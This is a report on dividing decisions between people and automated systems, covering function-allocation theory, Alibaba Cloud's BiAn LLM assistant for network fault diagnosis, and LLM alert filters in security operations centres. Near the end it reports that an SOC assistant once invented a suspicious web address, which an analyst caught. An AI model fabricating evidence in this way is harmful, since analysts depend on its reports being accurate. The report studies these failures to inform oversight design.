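# The human role in network and business decisions when machines process the information

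## Dividing decisions between people and machines: the basic ideas

At telephone companies, cloud providers, retailers, banks and insurers, software now processes most of the constant flow of measurements and records before any person sees it. The software raises alerts, forecasts demand, scores applications and settles most routine cases without help. People set the goals, look into what the software cannot resolve, approve changes, repair the automation and answer for the results. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term function allocation for dividing a system's tasks between the two. They have debated how to do this since 1951, and some of them think it is the wrong question.

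Organisations use machines to process information largely because people have limited attention. The American social scientist Herbert Simon described the problem in a classic 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost therefore falls on the reader, since the full cost of a newspaper, for example, includes the hours spent reading it.

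Simon drew a test for computer systems from this. A new system reduces the load on the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more of the information that other people used to receive than it sends out. Suppose that each day a monitoring program reads a million log entries (the records that network equipment automatically keeps of its own activity) and sends the engineers 50 warnings. If nobody read the log entries before, the program has saved no attention and has added 50 messages to the engineers' day. The warnings may well be worth the extra attention they take.

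Systems that do pass the test usually rely on triage, which means sorting incoming alerts or cases into those the software closes and those it passes to a person, called exceptions. Because the person sees only the exceptions, a case that the software closed wrongly tends to stay closed.

### Fitts's list and its critics

The first general attempt to divide tasks between people and machines came from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) makes eleven comparisons between people and the machines of the time. Paul Fitts and nine other psychologists wrote the report for the US board that was planning new air navigation equipment.

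| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
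| Inductive reasoning, from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

Read literally, the list is a rule for giving each task to whichever side does it better. Fitts and colleagues cautioned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. They wrote that nobody had built a machine capable of inductive reasoning, which machine learning now does by deriving rules from examples. According to *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024), researchers responded to changes of this kind by moving from fixed lists to dynamic function allocation, in which the division of tasks can shift during the work, for instance when an operator becomes overloaded.

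An old objection to fixed lists also applies to dynamic ones. Comparing a person with a machine at a task requires describing the task in terms that fit both. Once the description is exact enough, an engineer can in principle build a machine that does the task better, so the comparison will always favour the machine. Fitts had seen this problem by 1962, when he called list-making "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, recount this history and reply that the list gives a central place to human abilities that nobody can describe mechanically. That reply would have been stronger in 1951, because one of those abilities was inductive reasoning, which machines can now do to some extent.

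In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) made a different complaint about lists like Fitts's, which are nicknamed MABA-MABA after "men are better at, machines are better at". Such lists assume that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave the rest of the job as it was. Dekker and Woods argued that this never happens. Automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, and a list of who does what leaves out this main effect. A pilot with an autopilot does not steer for most of the flight, but has to keep track of what the autopilot is doing and be ready to take over, which is a different job with different ways of going wrong. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along.

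Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had reached a similar view from the study of industrial plants, arguing that automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. In the classic approach, the machine handles all the normal conditions and the operator is responsible for the abnormal ones, so the operator faces the difficult cases with little practice. More recent evidence supports this view less directly. For MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), researchers interviewed and held workshops with more than fifty companies about generative AI (software that produces text, images or code). One common use was to have the AI synthesise what several specialists might say, so that one employee could take on a project alone. This changes the employee's job, but a list of who does what would show only that a task had moved to the machine.

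De Winter and Dodou defend the list because an engineer can use it to decide whether to automate a given task, but cannot do so with theories about cooperation between people and machines. They add that the 1951 report had already raised many of the worries that later critics thought were their own. Their defence seems right but incomplete. The list predicts fairly well which tasks an organisation will automate, because routine, well-described work does tend to be automated first. But it gives little idea of what the remaining human job will be like, and Dekker and Woods have the stronger argument on that point.

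### One decision in four stages

Simon had offered another way to sort decisions in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). A decision is programmed to the extent that an organisation has a definite procedure for making it. One of Simon's examples was reordering office supplies. A nonprogrammed decision is new, unstructured or unusually important, and no existing procedure fits it. Simon's example was General Eisenhower's decision to launch the D-Day landings. Simon meant these as the two ends of a range. For a long time, computers could handle roughly the programmed end. Machine learning has extended what they can handle, since software can now decide cases for which nobody wrote a procedure by generalising from past ones.

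Most decisions at work fall somewhere between routine and unique, and most have several parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can choose separately how far to automate each stage.

Suppose a shop sells 12 packs of light bulbs a day. The supplier takes five days to deliver, and the owner likes to keep 20 packs in reserve, so the shop should reorder when stock falls to 80 packs (12 × 5 + 20).

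To acquire information, the software adds up deliveries and subtracts the sales that the tills record, which today leaves 78 packs. To analyse it, the software compares 78 with the threshold of 80 and calculates that the stock will last six and a half days. It then decides to buy 120 packs and acts by sending the order to the supplier. If it also checks that the packs arrived and corrects its forecast without waiting for anybody, the arrangement is a closed loop, in which software observes, decides, acts and checks the result.

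A manager could step in at any of these points. She could walk to the shelf and count the packs. She might know that a competitor down the road is closing, which would make 12 a day far too low. She could override the order, replacing the machine's decision with her own, and buy 200. Or she could telephone the supplier herself.

The usual compromise automates everything except the decision, which waits for the manager's approval. The manager can then miss errors made in the acquiring stage. Suppose a leak ruins 40 packs in the stockroom. The software still counts 110, but the shop has only 70, which is below the threshold for reordering. Since 110 is above the threshold, the software proposes no order, and the manager has nothing to approve. She fully controls the deciding stage, but that doesn't help her catch the error, and she will find out only when the shelf is empty.

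### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators often describe a person as in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must act before each decision takes effect, as when no order leaves the shop until the manager approves it. A person on the loop watches and can intervene. For example, orders might go out every evening unless the manager stops them. A person out of the loop does neither. Telecom operators grade whole systems on a related scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, and some laws have their own definitions of human involvement.

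These labels describe a person's position in one decision, and the same person can hold several at once. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two arrangements that railway operators are exploring for rescheduling trains after a disruption. In one, the AI system detects the problem, chooses a new plan and carries it out, while supervisors review its performance and adjust its settings, such as how long a delay must be before the system reacts. In the other, dispatchers and an AI assistant propose plans and check each other's. In the first arrangement, a supervisor who only reviews results afterwards is out of the loop for a train rerouted today, but if she changes the delay threshold she affects every later rerouting, which may matter more.

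Knowing that a person is in the loop also reveals little about how they work. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) found in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* that "in the loop" covers three very different ways of working with generative AI, which affect performance and skill development differently.

Being on the loop has a weakness that Fitts and colleagues identified at the start. They considered four designs for air traffic control and warned that one of them, automatic control with a human monitor, often might not work well. People become bored and inattentive during long periods of inactivity, and some fall asleep. They concluded that monitoring is one of the worst kinds of work to give a person who has to stay alert, and they preferred to have people do the active work and machines check it.

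A person who stays alert can still go wrong through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. People either accept a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The term applies only when the person has access to the other evidence. The manager shows automation bias if she can see the ruined packs from her desk and still trusts the count of 110. If she works in another city and has only the screen, her mistake has a different cause, and telling her to be more sceptical will not prevent it.

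### Four conditions for a meaningful role

In this report, a person's role in a decision is meaningful if they have the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. It is nominal if they are formally involved but lack any one of these. Being in the loop does not guarantee a meaningful role, and a supervisor on the loop can have one.

Fitts and colleagues stressed the need for information, writing that a controller cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. A controller who takes over from a failed automatic system after an hour on other work has full authority to act but lacks that understanding.

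In Mussi and colleagues' account of power grids, each decision has a last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will heat up and disconnect automatically in 15 minutes, and a change in generation takes 10 minutes to relieve it. The operator then has five minutes to decide. If she needs eight to work out what the alarm means, the change will come too late to keep the line connected.

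People can lose skills they don't use. The 1951 report gave the example of a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot and loses some ability to fly by hand. When the autopilot fails, that pilot may fly badly even with good instruments, plenty of time and full command of the aircraft.

A chain store manager lacks authority when she knows that a flood has closed the road to her shop but cannot change the order on a screen that head office controls. Designers sometimes have good reason to withhold authority. For safety, Fitts and colleagues wanted equipment that would make it impossible for an air traffic controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

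All four conditions change after a system goes into service. People lose skill as the software takes over more of the routine work, even if the design stays the same. They also have less time for each decision as volume grows. A reviewer who approves 40 changes in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each. At 400 changes she has 72 seconds for each, although her power to refuse them is the same.

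## Alibaba Cloud: engineers investigate the faults that software cannot clear

Alibaba Cloud rents computing power and storage to millions of customers, and by January 2025 its network connected 87 data centres in 29 regions. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company deals with faults in that network and how an AI assistant called BiAn helps its engineers find them. Most of the authors work at Alibaba Cloud, so this is a company's account of its own tool, but it is detailed and covers the tool's limits.

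Handling a fault can take five steps. Monitoring tools collect measurements, such as whether one device still answers another. Other software looks for anomalies in the measurements, such as a sudden rise in lost data, and tries to repair each one automatically, using rules that engineers have built up over years. If the rules cannot deal with an anomaly, the system reports an incident, and on-call engineers investigate, mainly to find out which device is at fault. The last step is mitigation, for instance taking the device out of service so that traffic goes around it.

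In a typical week the software repairs 2,377 anomalies by itself and passes 202 to engineers. People handle about 8% of the cases, or 29 a day. The software handles the other 92% without them, following rules that they wrote. Wang and colleagues don't report how many automatic repairs turned out to be wrong. Such errors matter even more in security monitoring, where an attacker may be behind the alert.

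### Why the remaining cases are hard

A single broken device sets off alarms on healthy ones. If a router fails, every device that was exchanging data with it may report a lost connection. One incident can involve hundreds of devices, each with hundreds of alerts. The alert data averages 26.4 MB per incident, the size of more than four million words of plain English text, and can exceed 1 GB.

During an outage, engineers start from the system's description of the incident, pick a few types of data, look at the alerts, and go back for more data until they feel confident. They often have to reach a conclusion before they have looked at everything. Finding the cause often takes more than ten minutes, which is longer than the company's service commitments allow, and the slowest cases take over half an hour.

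One incident began at 1:08 a.m. with heavy data loss in a data centre. Two minutes later, the system notified the on-call engineers that the link between two core routers, B2 and A1, was flapping (repeatedly going down and coming back). The link between A1 and another router, B3, then started flapping too. B2 stopped responding to the monitoring system's checks just over four minutes into the incident, but by then several other devices had too.

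An engineer suspected a recent service update. Checking the update history took more than two minutes and ruled it out. The team then investigated the drop in traffic and called in more colleagues. They identified device B2 as the likely cause almost 19 minutes after the first alert, confirmed it by tracing traffic through the device, and isolated it. The whole incident lasted 22 minutes.

The most useful clue had been available for 14 of those minutes. The engineers had the skill, the authority and, in principle, the information to fix the problem, but they lacked time to find the right alert among the rest. Once they had confirmed the cause, they isolated the router in about two minutes, which Wang and colleagues report is how long mitigation usually takes. This explains why the company built its assistant for diagnosis and left the rest of the workflow unchanged.

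### How BiAn ranks the suspects

BiAn takes its name from a mythical Chinese beast that could tell right from wrong. It runs on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. Before it starts, the monitoring system picks about six suspect devices, mostly those with the most alerts. BiAn then works in up to four steps:

1. It summarises the alerts. Eleven monitoring tools supply data, and a separate LLM agent condenses what each tool recorded about each device.
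2. It analyses each device on its own. Seven agents each look for one kind of trouble, such as congestion or a flapping link, following the procedures that engineers wrote for themselves.
3. It scores the suspects. Another agent compares the analyses and gives each device a score for how likely it is to be the cause. The scores add up to 1. Engineers decide beforehand how serious each kind of trouble is.
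4. If the scores do not point clearly to one device, it drops the least suspicious ones and scores the rest again, this time with a map of how they connect and a timeline of events.

The software calculates the entropy of the scores, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each device's score, to determine whether the fourth step is needed. Entropy is zero if one device has the whole score and highest if all the devices have equal scores. Stopping early in clear cases cuts processing time by 30% and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point.

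The map and the timeline help because faults spread. In one incident, two routers, A1 and A2, got equal scores because both were dropping traffic and had flapping links. The map showed that A2 sat directly above another affected device, which made it the more likely cause. Engineers took extra measurements and found a failed circuit board in A2 three minutes after they began. In another case, three devices seemed about equally likely to be the cause until the timeline showed that the alerts for one of them had come first. Engineers confirmed that this device was the cause in a minute and a half.

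LLMs can give different answers to the same question, so BiAn runs the final scoring three times and averages each device's rank. Suppose the first device scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 in the three runs, and the second scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The second device has the higher average score (0.47 against 0.43), but only because of one unusual run. BiAn puts the first device first because it ranked first in two runs, which gives it the better average rank (1.33 against 1.67).

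The whole process takes under 30 seconds and costs about 18 US cents per incident. Engineers need about a minute to get online and load the data, so the ranking is ready before they are. When Wang and colleagues replayed the 22-minute incident, BiAn ranked B2 first and B3 second in 28 seconds. The replay did not include the time an engineer would have needed to check that answer.

BiAn's developers first let its agents plan their own investigations, but the agents often repeated the same actions or failed to stop. The current version therefore follows fixed steps based on how experienced engineers work, which makes it easier to control but less flexible.

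### Why engineers get a list and make the decision

BiAn gives engineers a ranked list of suspect devices with an explanation for each, so if the first device is not at fault, they know where to look next. In tests on 357 past incidents, the faulty device came first in 95.5% of cases, in the top two in 98.6% and in the top three in 99.3%. BiAn put the wrong device first about 16 times, and in about 11 of those the faulty device was second.

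Engineers read BiAn's ranking, check some of the underlying data, then decide how to respond and act. Wang and colleagues built BiAn to assist engineers, not to replace them. BiAn's errors are a more practical reason to keep engineers involved. If the error rate held for all 202 weekly incidents, BiAn would put the wrong device first about nine times a week. Its accuracy also falls below 90% for high-risk incidents, because several problems often happen at once and make the data noisier.

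The BiAn paper also mentions that applying a fix to the wrong device is tolerable in most cases, which weakens the argument for having a person approve every diagnosis. For a low-risk incident with one clear suspect, it might be better to let software isolate the device and check whether the problem goes away. The argument for human approval is much stronger in high-risk incidents, where BiAn is least accurate and a wrong fix could remove capacity the network needs.

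Some of BiAn's errors are ones that only a person could catch, because of how the system works:

- The scores always add up to 1, so some device always comes first, even if none of the suspects is at fault. The monitoring system left the faulty device off the list of suspects in up to 2% of incidents, and in about 1% after the company improved the selection.
- BiAn assumes that each incident has one faulty device. If a bad update breaks two, engineers have to notice that the top two scores are close.
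- Some faults, such as routers that silently discard data, may produce no alerts at all. BiAn cannot find them, and an engineer who relies on the same alerts would struggle too.

Engineers may also know things about the network that are not in the data. *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Microsoft's Azure cloud. An LLM read an error message about a network device, concluded that the hardware had probably failed, and suggested confirming this with a standard diagnostic command. The engineers knew that the device was reserved for managing the machine and that a user's settings had included it by mistake. They also knew that the command never works in that environment, even when the hardware is fine. Anyone who ran it without knowing this could easily have taken its failure as proof that the hardware was broken.

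BiAn's explanations are supposed to help engineers catch such mistakes. But Wang and colleagues found that asking the LLM to explain itself made its scores more lopsided, for example 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, without making it more accurate. An engineer who sees 0.7 instead of 0.5 has reason to feel surer, although the ranking is no more likely to be right. Wang and colleagues treat the explanations as a way to build trust, and they admit that a correct ranking can come with a wrong explanation.

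### What the evaluation found

The main test ran during the ten months after BiAn went into service. The regular on-call engineers stayed ready for every incident while other engineers in "shadow" roles looked for the cause, one with BiAn and one with a version of RCACopilot, an earlier LLM tool that names only the general type of cause. The researchers compared both with fully manual investigations. The test compared different people on the same incident because an engineer's first investigation would influence a second. The researchers tried to match the engineers by expertise and had them take turns with both tools, but acknowledged that individual differences could still affect the results.

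With BiAn, engineers took on average 20.5% less time to find the root cause, and 55.2% less for high-risk incidents. Wang and colleagues say the gain is larger for these because a serious incident gives a person much more to read but takes BiAn no more time. These figures cover only the diagnosis. If a high-risk incident takes eight minutes to diagnose and two to fix, a 55.2% cut in diagnosis time would shorten the whole incident from ten minutes to about five and a half. Wang and colleagues do not report how many incidents they compared or how much the times varied, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

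The accuracy figures come from a separate test on the 357 past incidents, with no engineers involved. BiAn scored 95.5%, compared with 86.3% for Hot Device, a tool the company already used that picks the device with the most alerts. The often-quoted accuracy gain of 9.2% is the difference between the two programs' scores, in percentage points. The paper gives no accuracy figure for engineers working alone.

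The test cases also seem to have been mostly easy. BiAn was right on 95.7% of the incidents that engineers had solved within a minute, 92.9% of those that took one to five minutes, and a smaller share of longer ones. Its overall accuracy of 95.5% is possible only if roughly nine in ten test incidents were in the quickest group, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that finding a cause often takes more than ten minutes. Still, BiAn's advantage over the older tool, Hot Device, was largest on the longest incidents, all of which Hot Device got wrong.

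The choice of LLM made little difference, with accuracy ranging from 93.2% to 95.7% across the five 2024 models that Wang and colleagues tried. Much of the performance seems to come from the procedure around the model, since scoring the devices once, without the map or the timeline, gave only 87.2%.

After each incident, engineers also rated BiAn's explanation as not helpful (0), somewhat helpful (1) or very helpful (2). Most ratings for high-risk incidents were 1 or 2. The average rose and fell over the months, and the authors think this was because engineers expected more as the tool improved. The authors also say that engineers found some explanations useful even when BiAn had ranked the wrong device first, because the explanations pointed to relevant context.

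Longer instructions eventually made the LLMs perform worse, and the models sometimes skipped steps in their instructions. Because the network keeps changing, the company updates BiAn's instructions every few months with lessons from past incidents. For the hardest incidents, the updates raised accuracy on unseen cases from 36.7% to 50%.

### Would an engineer follow a wrong ranking?

Wang and colleagues measured BiAn's accuracy by itself and engineers' speed when using it. They did not compare how often engineers reach the right answer with and without BiAn. This is the biggest gap in the evaluation, because automation bias would appear in that comparison.

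If BiAn ranks a healthy router first, a careful engineer checks it, finds nothing wrong and moves on to the second device, which takes some time, while a trusting engineer names the healthy router as the cause and starts on the fix. The test measured how long engineers took to identify the cause, but the paper does not explain how wrong identifications were treated. If the clock stopped at the first answer, the trusting engineer would have looked faster than the careful one.

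Engineers' habits should reduce the risk of accepting a wrong answer from BiAn. They often review several of the top devices before deciding, and they took extra measurements in the case of router A2. They also discuss incidents afterwards, which should teach them where BiAn tends to fail. But BiAn saves the most time in high-risk incidents, where it is also least accurate and where engineers under pressure have the strongest reason to accept its answer. A reasonable explanation for the wrong device could be more dangerous than a bad one. In its questionnaire, the company asked whether the explanation for a wrong top device was reasonable, but the paper does not include the answers.

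The company could test this with fairly little effort. It has 357 past incidents with known answers, so it could replay some of them with the wrong device ranked first and see how many engineers notice. The result would also matter for BiAn, because the company updates BiAn's instructions using engineers' reviews of which device was really at fault. If engineers start to accept wrong rankings, or lose the skill to question them, those updates will reinforce BiAn's mistakes.

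According to *FaulT-Bench* (2026), developers have tested diagnosis systems, including Alibaba's, only on real faults with accurate reports. The developers have not measured how often a system reports a fault in a healthy network, or identifies the wrong device because the person reporting the problem did. *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (2026) tested newer models on 96 faulty networks and 40 healthy ones, and the unaided agents reported a fault in almost every healthy network.

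On the faulty networks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.67 for identifying the faulty devices, where 1 means that it named every faulty device and no others. Its score rose to 0.76 when it used a tool that applies formal rules about how faults cause symptoms. The test differs too much from Alibaba's for a direct comparison, but it supports Alibaba's decision to have BiAn start only after other software has detected a problem. An agent that watched the whole network by itself might give engineers far more false alarms to investigate.

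### Agents that diagnose and agents that make changes

BiAn reads data and makes suggestions but cannot change the network. Most published evidence on AI in network operations is about systems like this. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research up to August 2026 on LLMs that help run networks and computer systems. Of the 185 sources it analyses, 28 tested LLMs directly on this work, and 13 of those described systems doing actual operational tasks.

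| What the system may do | Systems | Where researchers tested them |
|---|---|---|
| Read data, answer questions or diagnose faults | 8 | 6 in live operations, 1 as an early live prototype, 1 in a controlled setting |
| Propose changes or make limited ones | 5 | 1 in live operations, 4 in controlled settings |
| Run a broad closed loop without people | 0 | None |

None of the studies tested the whole process of proposing a change, checking it independently, making it and undoing it if it went wrong. Bilal and colleagues conclude that the evidence is fairly strong for AI that reads and diagnoses and much weaker for AI that changes systems, but they stress that they are judging from a small and varied group of studies. They also point out that companies may run systems they have never described in public. The shortage of public evidence about these agents therefore does not prove that they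 perform badly.

Part of the gap exists because AI agents are hard to test. Their diagnoses can be tested safely on replayed incidents, but a wrong change to a live network can cut off customers. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025) rules out testing agents on live networks because of safety, privacy and reproducibility concerns. Researchers use simulated networks instead, which may lack the problems of real ones, such as outdated documents or missing data.

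Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, observe that LLMs increasingly interpret evidence and draft changes, while other software and approval procedures control whether a change goes ahead. Alibaba's automatic repairs fit this pattern. Software changes the network thousands of times a week without human approval, but it follows rules that engineers wrote for problems they already understood. The LLM works on unfamiliar problems, and a person decides what to do about them.

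Bilal and colleagues warn that human approval can fail because people are tired, short of time or too trusting, or because nobody is sure whose job it is. Among the 28 studies that tested LLMs directly, they found none that mainly set out to follow the people who work with such a system over a long period. They recommend recording separately each time an engineer accepts, modifies, rejects or overrides a proposal. At Alibaba, comparing such a record with the causes that engineers later confirmed would show how often they had followed BiAn to the wrong device.

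## Security monitoring: software decides which alerts an analyst sees

If software wrongly closes an alert about an intrusion, the case may never reach a person, because the intruder tries to stay hidden. The mistake is easier to catch when software wrongly marks a network fault as repaired, because customers tend to notice the fault.

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) monitor an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Some organisations run their own SOC, and others pay a specialist company.

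### From detection to response

Suppose somebody logs in to an employee's account from Paris at 9:00 and from Singapore at 9:20. Security staff call this an "impossible traveller" alert, and handling it can take four steps:

1. Detection: software collects records of logins, network traffic and running programs, and raises an alert when they match a rule or look unusual.
2. Triage: a junior analyst checks the alert and either closes it or escalates it. The employee may simply have switched on a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country.
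3. Investigation: a more experienced analyst works out what the account did after the Singapore login, for instance whether it opened payroll files.
4. Response: the team locks the account, cleans up any affected computers and writes a report.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations about where LLMs fit into this work. All had used LLMs. About half could imagine an LLM raising alarms, but they objected that alarms must not depend on chance and that a SOC produces too many log entries for an LLM to read. For triage, most wanted an assistant, not a replacement, although one security chief's company already used an LLM for some of its impossible-traveller alerts. In investigations, LLMs explain unfamiliar logs and write database queries. At the response stage, they mostly draft reports. One analyst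 thought letting an LLM lock accounts was too risky, but another argued that an administrator can unlock an account the next day, whereas delay helps the attacker.

Triage attracts the most automation because of the volume of alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the number at upwards of 3,000 a day for a large company and reports that many organisations never investigate nearly half of theirs. *CORTEX* (2025) gives the data breach at the US retailer Target as an example of the danger, because security tools had raised alerts that got lost among the rest.

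### The escalation rule

An alert should go to a person when the probability that it is real, multiplied by the cost of missing it, is greater than the cost of reviewing it:

*p* × cost of a miss > cost of review

Suppose an alert has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real and a ten-minute review costs $10. If the alert concerns a payroll server, where a missed attack would cost $50,000, the expected loss from ignoring it is $50, so a person should review it. If it concerns an isolated test machine, where a missed attack would cost $2,000, the expected loss is $2, so the software should close it.

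The rule assumes that a review always catches a real attack. If the analyst would catch only half of real attacks, reviewing the payroll alert is worth $25, which is still enough to justify it. The rule also assumes that the team can always buy another ten minutes of an analyst's time. Most teams have a fixed number of hours, so they should rank alerts by expected loss and work down the list until the hours run out.

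In a simulation of a large company's systems in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When analysts could handle only 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1% of the attacks.

Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, reject the rule's trade-off. They reason that an unnecessary review only adds one alert to the queue, while a missed threat can leave an intruder inside the network. Their program repeatedly rewrites the instructions for an LLM filter and accepts only versions that catch every threat in 100 past alerts. If no version succeeds, people review every alert. They tested the filter on four kinds of alert from a large company's SOC. On later alerts, it caught every threat in three kinds but only 80.7% in the fourth.

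A perfect score on past alerts is therefore a weak safeguard, and some of the later tests were small. One contained only five threats, and a filter that misses one threat in ten would catch all five 59% of the time. Chen and colleagues also treated the analysts' decisions as the correct answers, so if the analysts and the filter both wrongly dismissed an attack, it would count as a success for the filter.

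### A filter at work on 10,000 alerts

Suppose a security operations center receives 10,000 alerts a day and 10 of them are real. Its filter passes 99% of the real alerts to analysts and closes 95% of the harmless ones.

| Alerts per day | Real | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by detection software | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Passed to analysts | 9.9 | 499.5 | 509.4 |
| Closed by the filter | 0.1 | 9,490.5 | 9,490.6 |

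Reviewing 509 alerts at ten minutes each takes about 85 hours, or the full shifts of 11 analysts. About one in 51 of the alerts they open is real. Every ten days, the filter closes one alert about a real attack without an analyst seeing it.

This is still far better than having no filter. Reviewing all 10,000 alerts would take 1,667 hours a day. If the 11 analysts picked alerts at random, they would review 5% of them and find one attack every two days, compared with almost ten a day using the filter.

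The share of alerts closed, the figure a manager is most likely to watch, is a poor measure of safety. This filter closes 94.9% of all alerts. A much worse filter that passed only 60% of real attacks would also close 94.9%, because real attacks are such a small share of alerts. In Canale's simulation, an LLM removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also closed between 31% and 44% of the attacks.

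Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found something similar when they gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, 225 of them related to the attack. The agents could search the surrounding logs before deciding. Five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When agents were asked to review their own decisions, they corrected 16 wrong ones but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

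They then designed a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% and sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the earlier designs.

The improvement is large, but the test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a filter that passed only alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Real attacks also made up 18% of the sample, compared with 0.1% in the worked example, so the share of alerts sent to analysts would probably be quite different in a working SOC.

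### Finding the attacks that the filter closed

In the worked example, the obvious safeguard of rechecking closed alerts at random would rarely find a missed attack, because only about one closed alert in 95,000 is a real attack. An analyst team that rechecked 100 a day would spend nearly 17 hours a day on it and find an attack roughly once every two and a half years.

Random checks are also slow to reveal that a filter has got worse. If the filter started passing only 90% of real attacks to analysts, it would close one real attack every day, but the team would wait about three months to find the first one. Chen and colleagues use sampled checks of closed alerts to decide when to rebuild their filter. This is more practical with their data because threats made up between 3% and 44% of the later alerts.

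Planted test alerts reveal the filter's misses faster. The team creates realistic signs of an attack, sends them through the normal system and counts how many the filter closes. Since the team knows which alerts it planted, nobody has to search for the misses. If the team planted ten a day, a filter that passes 99% of them to analysts would close one about every ten days, and a filter that had slipped to 90% would close one a day. Analysts would spend at most 100 minutes a day on the planted alerts that reached them, and the team could also see whether they recognised them.

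Planted alerts cover only the kinds of attack that somebody thought to imitate. Canale set out to test a design that replaces periodic audits with continuous simulated attacks. The results give a reason for caution, because a complete detection system that found 61% of simulated attacks found only 17% when the attacks were of types left out of its tuning.

Targeted sampling can help with unfamiliar attacks, because the team rechecks real alerts that the filter had weak reasons to close. One such group is alerts for which an agent's searches returned no records, since the agent may have searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Tsegai and colleagues found that four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts in this group.

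Suppose that each day the filter closes 500 alerts after a search finds nothing, and that these alerts contain 80% of the attacks it misses. Rechecking 100 of them a day would find a missed attack about every two months, while the random check, with the same effort, needs two and a half years to find one. The gain depends entirely on choosing the right group, so it makes sense to keep rechecking a small random sample too.

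### What analysts ask for and which judgments they keep

The alerts that pass the filter reach an analyst who may also have an AI assistant. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 logged queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024.

| Purpose of the query | Share |
|---|---|
| Understanding or writing computer commands | 31% |
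| Writing or editing text, such as incident reports | 22% |
| Understanding or writing code and scripts | 11% |

Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to decide for themselves. That may be right, but limits on what GPT-4 could see also discouraged such questions. It had no access to the company's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often lacked the information needed for a verdict. Use was also uneven, with one analyst sending about 600 of the queries. CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research, plans a follow-up using two years of data.

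*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university's SOC, where two researchers worked as analysts and built an AI assistant with access to each case. It searched the logs, looked up suspicious addresses and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation, but it could not change any system. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose themselves.

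The analysts reused some or all of the assistant's text on 98 of the alerts (91%). They kept its verdict less often, on 72 (67%), and deleted its recommended action on 34, usually leaving most of the report unchanged.

Much of the disagreement came from the analysts' local knowledge. The assistant labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of these involved a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. That looks suspicious in most companies, but the analysts knew that students at the university routinely do it.

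Banstola and colleagues see these corrections as some reassurance that analysts did not trust the assistant blindly. They also report that it once invented a suspicious web address, which an analyst caught by asking where it came from. But nearly all the corrections went in one direction. Analysts never added an action that the assistant had not recommended, and the study's counts imply that they closed as harmless all 38 alerts that the assistant had labeled harmless. Any attack the assistant missed would most likely be among those 38, which nobody independently rechecked.

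The assistant probably saved time. One analyst took a median of 7.6 minutes per alert, compared with an estimate of about 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, within that analyst's estimate for complex alerts but well above the 8 minutes estimated for routine ones. The three heaviest users estimated their savings at roughly 30% to 50%, but the study had no measured times for manual work.

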